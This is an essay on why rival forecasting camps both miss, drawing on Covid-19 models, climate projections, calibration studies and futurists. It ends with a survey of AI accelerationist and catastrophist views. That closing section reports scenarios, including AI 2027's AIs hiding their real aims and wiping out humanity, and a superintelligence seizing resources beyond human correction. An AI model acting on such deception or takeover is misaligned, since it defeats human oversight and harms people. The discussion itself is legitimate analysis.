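The last number comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as reported in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. The toll was about a hundred times Ioannidis's figure and roughly half the estimate for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop. It was also close to the estimate for milder measures, but mostly by coincidence, because that scenario had a single, fairly short epidemic and no vaccine. The real epidemic came in several waves and produced new variants, and Americans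 began getting vaccinated in December 2020, nine months after the report.

### What the response changed and what people misjudged

Closures and caution reduce deaths, so they can help explain why fewer than 2.2 million Americans died, but not why more than 10,000 did. In the invented example, the optimists missed because people relaxed after hearing them. The same explanation would work for the 10,000 figure only if Ioannidis's essay had made Americans careless. Most people became far more cautious that month, and Ioannidis himself supported the first lockdowns in interviews. His figure was too low mainly because it assumed too few infections. Even with the higher fatality rate that the Imperial team used, 3.3 million infections would have meant only about 30,000 deaths.

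The high forecasts are harder to judge. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, rejected the idea that strict measures explained the huge gap between many forecasts and the outcomes. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things, and admitted that one of them had also made a failed forecast.

The best evidence against this view comes from very short forecasts. In *A case study in model failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues checked four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York. Ioannidis and colleagues report that models failed even at predicting the next day's deaths. People who die tomorrow usually caught the virus weeks ago, so nobody can change tomorrow's toll by acting on a forecast today. Those misses came from the models or from the death counts, which were unreliable.

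Forecasts had also been much too high for the 2009 swine flu epidemic, which did not lead to a lockdown. Modelling gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain, and 457 people died.

Other evidence comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. It predicted that if American states reopened, 350,000 people would die of Covid by the end of June 2020, 233,000 of them because of the reopening. Many states did reopen, but only about a third as many people died as forecast. The error may have been about behaviour rather than the virus, since people can stay cautious after the law stops requiring it.

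Two of the failed forecasts listed by Ioannidis and colleagues are doubtful examples. They say a Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, when there were 896. But in the hospital's sentence that they quote, "over the next month" refers to the gradual lifting of restrictions, and the sentence leaves unclear when the deaths would occur. They also counted as a failure a June warning by Ashish Jha of Harvard that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September, because daily deaths had since fallen below the rate Jha assumed. They noted in the August version of their article that daily deaths had risen again, and the country did pass 200,000 in late September.

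The preprint was itself premature. It compared about 450,000 deaths worldwide by 18 June 2020 with the more than 50 million deaths from the 1918 influenza. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths the pandemic caused indirectly.

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* answers a critic who had blamed modelling for the panic. It points out that the highest projected death tolls were explicit calculations of what would happen without any measures, and adds that a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to reduce infections. The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb held that "Both forecasters and their critics are wrong", a line quoted in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the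 positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Taleb thought the uncertainty was impossible to measure and the risks so lopsided that governments should stop the spread, whatever the forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a long lockdown has large costs too, and compared it to asking the Dutch to leave the Netherlands because it might flood.

Later checks of the forecasts support both the critics and the modellers. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models listed by the CDC did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. A model that does worse than that assumption is of little use, however people respond to it. But *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) found that sudden policy changes made forecasts worse,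 so some of the modellers' errors came from not foreseeing what governments would do.

### Can anyone test "our warning prevented it"?

People who predict a disaster that doesn't happen can say that their warning prevented it, and people who warn about AI may one day say so too. The objection is that forecasters can then claim to have been right whatever happens, because nobody can observe the same country without the warning.

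Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* estimates the deaths prevented in eleven countries by subtracting the deaths that occurred from those that the researchers' own model projected without any measures. If that projection was too high, the excess is counted as lives saved. The estimate also includes any deaths avoided through precautions that people would have taken on their own, and Ferguson and colleagues had expected people to take such precautions.

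Comparing places that responded differently is a better test than comparing the outcome with the forecast. Suppose a model projects 700 deaths per 100,000 people if nobody does anything. One town closes its schools and bars and has 100 deaths per 100,000, so the modellers say the closures prevented 600. A similar town stays open, and phone records show that people went out almost as much as before. It has 300 deaths per 100,000. The closures probably prevented about 200, and the projection was about 400 too high.

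Real places always differ in more than how they respond to an epidemic. Ferguson and colleagues cited American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic, where those that acted early had lower death rates overall. Ioannidis and colleagues thought this evidence was weak because it was a century old, concerned a different virus and did not adjust for other differences between the 43 cities. Even taken at face value, it showed a fall in total deaths of only 10 to 20%, whereas the Imperial model projected that British deaths would fall from 510,000 to around 20,000. But Ferguson and colleagues noted that infections came back in the 1918 cities after controls were lifted, while the Imperial scenario kept controls available until a vaccine arrived. The 1918 figures are therefore weak evidence of how many lives measures can save if they last until people are vaccinated.

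Ioannidis and colleagues also accept some comparisons between countries, crediting Singapore and Taiwan with stopping the first wave through early, intensive testing. They therefore agree that a country's response could make a large difference. Their dispute with the modellers is mostly about which measures worked and what harm they did.

Even if the measures worked, the warning may not have caused them. Many countries had already acted before the Imperial report, often after seeing hospitals fill up in China and Italy. The evidence that the warning mattered is stronger in Britain, where Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy. They also wrote that estimates of the demand for intensive care had doubled in the days before the report. But those new estimates came partly from Italian and British hospitals, so ministers might have changed course without the simulation.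 Comparing places with and without lockdowns can't show whether the warning caused them, because people in both had usually heard the same warnings. A better test would be whether, among similar places, officials who received the forecast earlier also acted earlier.

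## The objection that one camp is often right

Shared assumptions, the demand for confident pundits and the effects of publishing a forecast could all explain why both camps miss, but there is little to explain if double misses are not especially common. A sceptic can argue that one side turns out to be right in many disputes, and that most double misses come from how people tell stories about the future and which ones they choose to remember.

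### Why two careful stories both fail

Suppose a forecaster describes the next ten years in ten steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The forecaster has judged every step well, since each was likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

A rival then tells a different ten-step story, judged just as well, that cannot come true if the first one does. Because the stories exclude each other, the chance that one of them comes true is the sum of their chances, about 21.5%. Both therefore fail at least 78% of the time. They are more likely to both fail if they agree on nine steps and differ on the tenth, because two conflicting versions of the same step can't both be 80% likely. If the versions are 80% and 20% likely, both stories fail about 87% of the time.

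A grader who marked each story only as a whole would usually fail both forecasters. But if a story's ten steps don't depend on one another, about eight of them happen on average, so marking each step separately would give the same forecaster about 80%.

Every extra step makes a story less likely. If each step has an 80% chance, a three-step story has a 51% chance and a five-step story has a 33% chance. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step must be about 93% likely. People seem to overlook this when they read a vivid account, as Tetlock's exercise on Canada's possible futures suggested.

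If a camp's detailed story doesn't come true, that is poor evidence that the camp was wrong about the outcome. Imagine two friends who disagree about whether a village bakery will last five years. The pessimist predicts that a supermarket will open in the spring and undercut the bakery, and that the owner will sell to a nephew who gives up within a year. That exact sequence may have a 3% chance. But the bakery could also close because of the rent, a fire or the owner's bad back, and the chance that it closes for some reason may be 60%. If the rent goes up and the bakery closes, the pessimist was right that it would close but wrong about the cause.

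Andrei Amalrik's forecast of the Soviet collapse was wrong in its details but right that the state would not last. Comparing the camps' main claims is fairer than comparing their stories, and by that standard both sides are wrong less often. Two opposing camps can both be wrong only when a question has more than two possible answers. If the question is whether a country will still exist in ten years, one of them has to be right.

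The drawback of this reply is that people often need the details. A government preparing for the end of the Soviet Union would have wanted to know whether to expect a civil war. If a camp is right only after its critics have removed everything specific from its forecast, the forecast may be true but of little use.

### Which disputes people remember

People tend to retell a forecasting dispute when its outcome surprised them, and an outcome that neither side expected is surprising almost by definition. People rarely write books about two economists who disagreed over next year's growth when one of them was roughly right.

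A preference for retelling surprises can distort our sense of how often both camps miss. Suppose that both camps miss in 200 of 1,000 public disputes and one camp is about right in the other 800. If people keep retelling half of the double misses but only one in twenty of the rest, they remember 100 double misses and 40 disputes in which one camp was about right. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that both camps miss 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

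The numbers are invented, but the problem affects every case people usually cite. They cite the fall of the Soviet Union and the American energy forecasts of the 1970s because the forecasts went so wrong. Such cases can show how both camps come to miss, and they are useful for studying shared assumptions or publicity, but they provide almost no evidence of how often both camps miss.

Some of the selection also works the other way. People like stories about ignored prophets, such as Milton Friedman on inflation, so famous disputes may include too many lone voices who were exactly right. Both kinds of selection probably leave out ordinary disputes, in which one camp was somewhat closer and both sides moved on.

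The sceptic also objects that saying both sides were wrong makes the speaker look wiser than either, even if the speaker never made a forecast. It can also hide a large difference in accuracy. The two best-known early figures for American deaths from Covid-19 were both wrong, but the low one was off by a factor of about a hundred and the high one by a factor of about two. People now say that both sides are wrong about AI, but some forecasters there have also been much closer than others.

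A forecast can be closer to what happened than its rival and still be of little use, though. Dupree's revised forecast of American energy use was closer than the original, but a utility that relied on it to plan its power stations would still have built far too many. Which camp was closer matters when the closer forecast would have led to a good decision, or at least a much better one than its rival.

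### The climate models

In the long public dispute over climate change, one camp's forecasts have mostly held up. Warming today is "pretty much what past climate models projected it would be", according to RealClimate (2019), a website where climate scientists write. Its writers were responding to the claim that models are only approximations and so have no predictive power, which they had been checking against measurements for years.

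The full test is in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide levels, and found eleven, containing 14 projections. They added one projection from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate body, for a total of 17 published between 1970 and 2001. They left a 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it.

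The study compared each projection with the temperatures measured between its publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% margin of error on the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection depends on physics, which determines how much a given amount of greenhouse gas will warm the planet, and on an assumption about how much gas people will emit. Climate modellers are experts on the physics but not on economic growth or energy policy. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each model warmed for a given *forcing*, meaning the extra heat that human emissions trap, measured in watts per square metre. They scaled the answer to 3.7 watts, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

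implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature) ÷ (change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.6 degrees of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, but the forcing rose by only 1.0 watt and the world warmed by 0.5 degrees. The projection was 20% too warm. Both sets of figures imply 1.85 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the error came from the emissions the projection assumed, not from its physics.

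| Test | Consistent with measurements | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

The most argued-over projection is the one James Hansen, who later won the bet on the warmest year, presented to Congress in 1988. His team had published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of gases that includes those that damage the ozone layer. After correcting for forcing, the projected warming was about a fifth too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which was within the margin of error. The actual warming fell between the scenarios, with A and B too warm and C too cool.

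This correction for wrong emissions assumptions resembles the excuses forecasters make after a miss, such as "our warning prevented it", but it is easier to check. Scientists can measure greenhouse gases in the air, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Hausfather and colleagues also applied the correction to every model, including those whose results it made worse. Five of the seven projections that had failed now passed. Two still failed, and a 1970 projection that had passed now failed because it had reached about the right temperature with the wrong sensitivity.

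Several of the earliest climate models were right partly by luck. They assumed that the air would warm at once and ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

The modellers still have the better record. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, and every projection scored above zero on the simple comparison of temperatures. That is especially impressive for the projections from the 1970s, when many scientists thought that the world had been cooling for decades. The assumption of no change only approximates the critics' views, since some of them may have expected a little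 warming. But the study also found no systematic error in either direction.

One of its writers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's 1988 projection, so he was partly grading his own institution. The team published its data and code, so anyone can repeat the test. Stephen Schneider, who later signed Paul Ehrlich's fifteen wagers, co-wrote a 1971 projection that was much too cool and a 1981 projection that was too warm.

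The study measured only the average surface temperature, so it doesn't show how much harm the warming will do, and both camps could still be wrong about that. Most of the projections also had carbon dioxide rising too fast, in some cases twice as fast as it did. Like the energy analysts of the 1970s, the modellers had overestimated a quantity that depended on what people would do.

### Bracketing and what an average gains

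Even if one camp is often right, it also matters how often the outcome falls outside both forecasts rather than between them. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, a 2006 paper by the decision researchers Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, points out that when the outcome falls between two estimates, their average must do better than the typical judge, because the two errors partly cancel out. When both estimates are too high or both are too low, the errors don't cancel.

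Suppose one camp forecasts 20 and the other 60, so that their average is 40.

| Outcome | Error of the forecast of 20 | Error of the forecast of 60 | Mean of the two errors | Error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 55 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If the outcome is 45, picking a camp by coin toss gives an average error of 20, while averaging the forecasts gives an error of 5. If the outcome is 80, both methods give an average error of 40. As the table shows, averaging reduces the expected error by the smaller of the two forecasts' errors when the forecasts bracket the outcome, and doesn't reduce it otherwise.

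The table compares the average with a randomly chosen camp, which is a low standard. If the outcome is 55, the average is 15 out while the higher camp is only 5 out, so a listener who knew which camp to trust should have ignored the other. The average beats both camps only if the outcome falls in the middle half of the gap between them, here between 30 and 50. So even when the outcome lies between the camps, "the truth lies somewhere in the middle" is good advice less often than people think.

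Whether averaging helps also depends on how error is measured. If the penalty is the square of the error, averaging helps even when the outcome is 80. The two camps' squared errors are 3,600 and 400, with a mean of 2,000, while the average forecast's squared error is 1,600. But if the penalty is proportional to the error, averaging gains nothing in this case.

People tend to underrate averaging. The experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* confirmed that many wrongly think the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the typical judge's estimate. Minson and colleagues (2011) note that averaging can help much more when the two estimates fall on either side of the right answer. Summarizing earlier work, they add that people who see another person's estimate consistently give it too little weight. Members of a camp presumably give their opponents' estimates even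 less weight.

Two forecasts are less likely to bracket the outcome when their errors are more closely correlated. Suppose neither forecaster leans high or low and their errors follow bell curves. If the errors are unrelated, the forecasts bracket the outcome half the time. If the correlation is 0.5, they do so a third of the time, and if it is 0.8, about a fifth. Two economists with the same data and training will therefore often both be too high or both too low. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says that bracketing requires people with different perspectives, information and training.

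Averaging many economists' forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that averaging five to ten representative forecasters gives most of the gain available from a larger group, and that the gain is greater for inflation than for economic growth. Even for inflation, the gain can vanish when it matters most. In early 2021, no average of the private forecasts would have predicted the coming rise in inflation.

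Rival camps should bracket the outcome more often than two economists chosen at random, because one camp leans high and the other leans low, unless the future is much more uncertain than their disagreement suggests. Suppose the best possible estimate is 40, and the camps forecast 20 and 60. If the outcome typically falls within about 10 of the best estimate (a standard deviation of 10), it lands above or below both forecasts only 5% of the time. That rises to 32% if the standard deviation is 20, and 62% if it is 40.

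Some of this research also supports the sceptic. *decision making*, an online text that draws on a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, says that a crowd tends to be less accurate than the best forecaster, picked in advance, when forecasters differ greatly in skill and their forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth. If one camp understands the subject and the other doesn't, as with the climate models, averaging their forecasts gives a worse result than using the good one alone. But it is hard to pick the better camp before the outcome is known.

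### Ranges that are too narrow

Outcomes should rarely fall outside both forecasts if the two camps mark the limits of what well-informed people think possible. But there is good evidence that well-informed people set those limits much too close together.

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, what the S&P 500 share index would return over the next year. They also gave a low and a high estimate, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the first and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the second. The return should have landed between the two 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that it did so in only 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts. Even in the calmest quarters, the rate was 59%.

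If the low figure had been one camp's forecast and the high figure another's, the outcome would have fallen outside the range between them almost 64% of the time. The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. The matching range of historical yearly returns was 42.2 points wide, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. Only 5% to 8% of those invited usually answered the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical. But the executives could easily have looked up past returns, and their jobs required them to plan for uncertain sales and profits.

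The crash of 2008 does not fully explain the executives' misses. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), added forecasts made from the autumn of 2011 to 2017, and in those years the actual return fell within the executives' ranges only 24.0% of the time. Over the whole period they forecast an average return of about 5.0%, and the actual average was also 5.0%, so as a group they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Their forecasts failed because their ranges were too narrow.

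The executives learned little from their misses. Boutros and colleagues tracked people who had answered repeatedly and found that those who missed widened their next range by about 15%, or 2 points on a range of about 12. At that pace, they would need roughly fourteen misses to reach the width of about 41 points that the follow-up calculated from returns since 1950. But executives widened their next range by 3 points after their first miss and not at all by their ninth. Those whose first forecasts had been the most overconfident adjusted least, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs, who changed their minds least when events went against them.

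People are overconfident outside finance too. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, the answer typically lies inside only 30% to 60% of the time, and in some experiments the ranges are only 40% as wide as they should be. Professional forecasters of the American economy have been 53% sure of their predictions on average and right 23% of the time. The size of the error varies with the subject and how the question is asked, so it is hard to correct by multiplying every range by a fixed number. In *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, Jon Baron says that no mathematical method will work consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot.

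The narrowness of forecasters' ranges is better evidence that both camps often miss than the famous cases are. For example, a pessimist might expect shares to return 0% next year, with a range from −7% to 7%, while an optimist expects 10%, with a range from 3% to 17%. These ranges are about as wide as the executives' were, and together they run from −7% to 17%. In the historical record, 80% of yearly returns fell between −12.5% and 28.1%. If returns follow a bell curve that matches those figures, they land outside both camps' ranges about 45% of the time.

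Pooling several forecasters' ranges helps, as it did in the Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, but the pooled ranges can still be too narrow if the forecasters share some of their errors.

### What the accurate futurists knew

Futurists, who describe the world decades ahead, provide a harder test of the sceptic's argument. Their forecasts are full of detail, so simple arithmetic suggests that most should fail, and most do. About 7% of a widely cited list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil came true exactly as written, as did about 3% of those in the first part of the physicist Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997) and about 10% of those in Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998). Other well-known futurists, such as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to grade.

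These grades are strict, and grading is partly subjective. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were right or essentially right. Holden Karnofsky, who has compared several futurists' records, rated Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 correct ones to advertise.

Most of these futurists were optimists about technology, and they tended to make the same mistake. They took an exponential trend, assumed it would continue or speed up, and expected it to solve largely unrelated problems. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. In the United States it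 was rising by about 0.2 years every year.

A more casual look at the pessimists' record suggests that they did no better. When the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich had predicted for the 1970s did not happen, a later edition of *The Population Bomb* changed the date to the 1970s and 1980s. The physicist Gerard O'Neill tried to correct for earlier futurists' underestimates of spaceflight, and wrongly predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

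Some forecasters did much better. In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge published nine gradable predictions about his industry, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half came true as written, and most of the others were close. In internal memos from the early and mid-1990s, Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other leaders at Microsoft foresaw much of how the internet would develop, including the web browser's growth into a platform more important than the operating system. They also described how Microsoft might fail to control that platform, which is what happened.

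These people knew their subject in detail and looked hard at their own failures. Yegge thought other people had graded him too generously, and Microsoft's leaders wrote about the products they had misjudged. By contrast, the futurists tended to write about fields they understood only in outline, and Kurzweil kept the same method after most of its predictions had failed.

Detailed knowledge of a field made no difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study, but his experts faced a different task from Yegge and Gates. They had to say whether specific events would happen, often in politics, where a single decision can change the outcome. Yegge and Gates mostly judged whether a trend in their own industry would continue, and they worked inside companies that saw the data before outsiders did. Microsoft could also help bring about some of what its leaders predicted. But inside knowledge isn't enough.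 Steve Ballmer, who led Microsoft after Gates, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

The successful forecasts are a less fair sample than the failed ones. The futurists come from a list that Wikipedia's editors compiled without regard to accuracy, but Yegge and Gates are known as good forecasters because their forecasts came true. Someone else at a software company in 1995 probably wrote an equally well-informed memo that was wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 bets out of 23, but he mostly takes the safe side of a bet that someone else has made unwisely, and for one of them he offered odds of 100 to 1. That is good judgement, but it would never lead him to forecast a great change before it was nearly certain.

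### How much of the claim survives

The claim that optimists and pessimists both miss is safe if it means that neither camp's detailed picture of the future will come true. A picture with many details is unlikely to be right in all of them, and the futurists' grades support this. It is also fairly safe to say that outcomes will often fall outside both camps' ranges, since even experts who lean neither way give ranges that are far too narrow.

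The stronger claim, that usually neither camp's main idea turns out right, has much less support. The climate projections are a clear case against it, and people chose most of the cases in its favour because both sides had failed. Someone who hears two camps argue has no good reason to assume in advance that both are wrong, or that the truth lies halfway between them.

Nobody seems to have counted how often one camp is right in a fair sample of public disputes. Tetlock's study comes closest, but it scored individual experts on set questions and did not pair up opposing camps. A researcher could build a fair sample from, say, every dispute about the future on the opinion pages of a few newspapers in a given year. They would have to write down each camp's main claim, how to measure it and when to check it, without knowing what happened. Otherwise the choice of measure and date could settle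 the result, as it did in the reruns of the Simon–Ehrlich bet. Anyone who reads old newspapers now knows how the disputes ended, so the safest method is to choose disputes that are still open, agree on the terms, and wait.

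## What AI accelerationists and catastrophists predict, and what both assume

The dispute over artificial intelligence is still open, but one early round is old enough to check against later events. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about how quickly an AI could become powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and some later summaries. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the exchange has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

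### A machine in a basement or growth across an economy

Yudkowsky forecast that a single AI would eventually learn to improve itself and, within weeks or even hours, become far more capable than anything else on Earth. He called this "FOOM" and said a two-year leap would also fit his argument. Hanson summed up the claim as a "small project machine in a basement" taking over the world without warning, and thought it very unlikely.

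Yudkowsky's main reason was feedback. Human researchers improve computers, but their own brains stay the same, whereas an AI that does the research would get better at research each time it improved itself. He compared the two to an investor who collects the same interest on a bond each year and one who uses the interest to buy more bonds. A fixed yearly gain m gives an ability of y = m·t after t years. If the gain is proportional to ability, so that dy/dt = m·y, ability compounds as y = e^(m·t).

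Small differences in the strength of the feedback lead to very different growth. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and improves each year at a rate equal to its ability raised to some power. If the power is one half, ability reaches 2.25 after one year and 4 after two. If the power is 1, it reaches 2.7 and then 7.4. If the power is 2, it becomes infinite at the end of the first year, though in practice it would grow only until it hit a physical limit. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

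Hanson answered that in any economy dozens of things speed one another up, yet the economy still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can predict explosive growth. He counted only three events that had greatly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains from farming and industry were shared more widely than those from the arrival of humans, because useful knowledge spread from one group to the next.

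Hanson also had a test case in the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools, which would then help build still better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video calls and linked documents. But the team never got far ahead of anyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements from many builders and users, however good the first ideas are.

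Hanson best understood a future of brain emulations, which are software copies of particular people made by scanning their brains in great detail. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would be little more than a year ahead of its rivals. Cheap copies would then do most of the work, and the economy would settle into much faster growth.

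Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, argued that even this slower route could end with one group in charge, because a government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies that all shared its aims. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street to debate whether the first movers in AI would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, Hanson's side led by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided.

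### How the AI that came compares

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson forecast that AI would come from a few companies training very large neural networks at rapidly growing cost. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs improve. Some of their narrower claims can still be scored, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a scorecard on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Hanson did a little better.

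Hanson's best claim is about computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate". Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply more computation to old methods. He expected future machines' abilities to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". The next year AlexNet, an image-recognition program, ran a much larger network than before on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

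A commenter on the scorecard objected that training a model takes enormous computing power but running it takes much less, so a laptop can run a fairly good one. The writer replied that such small models are much worse than the big ones and can't keep learning, whereas the AI Yudkowsky imagined could. That seems right, though Yudkowsky may still be correct that a cleverer method would need far less hardware. Nobody has found one, and someone who believed him in 2008 would have been surprised by the following decade.

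Yudkowsky clearly won his argument with Hanson about hand-built knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts about the world as logical statements, and thought machines would be able to use such a database long before they could read ordinary writing. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of Cyc as bogus. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing, and their makers did not need Cyc.

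The disagreement about insight is harder to score. Yudkowsky thought about ten deep ideas separated the machines of his time from superhuman machines, while Hanson expected many small ideas. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said its GPT-4 model improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small changes, which favours Hanson's view. But nearly all leading language models use one fairly simple design, the transformer, and some commenters on the scorecard thought scale explained most of the later gains.

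The evidence on data is also mixed. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little of it, and he felt vindicated in 2017 when AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that it was a narrow tool, and his view had always allowed such tools to progress quickly. The most general systems have since learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters a great deal.

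Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, so that improvements would spread between projects, while Yudkowsky expected each project's improvements to stay within it. Engineers do now share methods easily, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. But commenters pointed out that developers still can't simply merge the knowledge of two separately trained language models, and that companies often retrain from scratch. Brain emulation seems as distant as it did in 2008, so Yudkowsky was right that AI would come first.

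*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration probably comes from AI itself. This is the feedback Yudkowsky described, but it is happening in a large company with huge data centres. The main question of the debate is still open, because a doubling of speed could be the start of an explosion or one more step in Hanson's smoother growth.

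### The positions today

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that the main danger is delay. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He described intelligence as "the ultimate engine of progress".

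Effective accelerationism is an online movement that began in 2022. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, described growth in intelligence and energy use as something like a law of nature that people should help along. They also declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so they would not necessarily mind if machines took over from people.

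Yudkowsky is now the best-known catastrophist. He and Nate Soares gave their forecast in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, a machine better than humanity at almost every mental task, built with anything like current methods. They argue that engineers grow today's AI rather than design it line by line, so nobody can choose what it ends up wanting. In their view, a much smarter machine with strange goals would take the resources it needed, and people would have no second chance to correct the mistake. They think the outcome is easy to predict but the date is hard, so they don't give a date.

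*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with 200 times the computing power that GPT-4 needed, then uses its AIs to speed up its own research. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, and AIs that have been hiding their real aims wipe out humanity. They keep some engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" to watch over the AIs' work and approve of it. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside experts and switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The world becomes rich, and a small committee holds most of the power.

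*AI 2027* was intended as an accurate prediction, but reaching 2028 without the event would not by itself prove it wrong. Its authors have explained that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their median was somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% evenly over the following twenty years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will still probably come later.

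Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole picture. They compare AI to electricity, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they divide its path into society into four stages: companies develop models, companies turn them into products, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. An AI that improved its own design would still face these outside limits. When people ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer "pretty much like the world in 2025".

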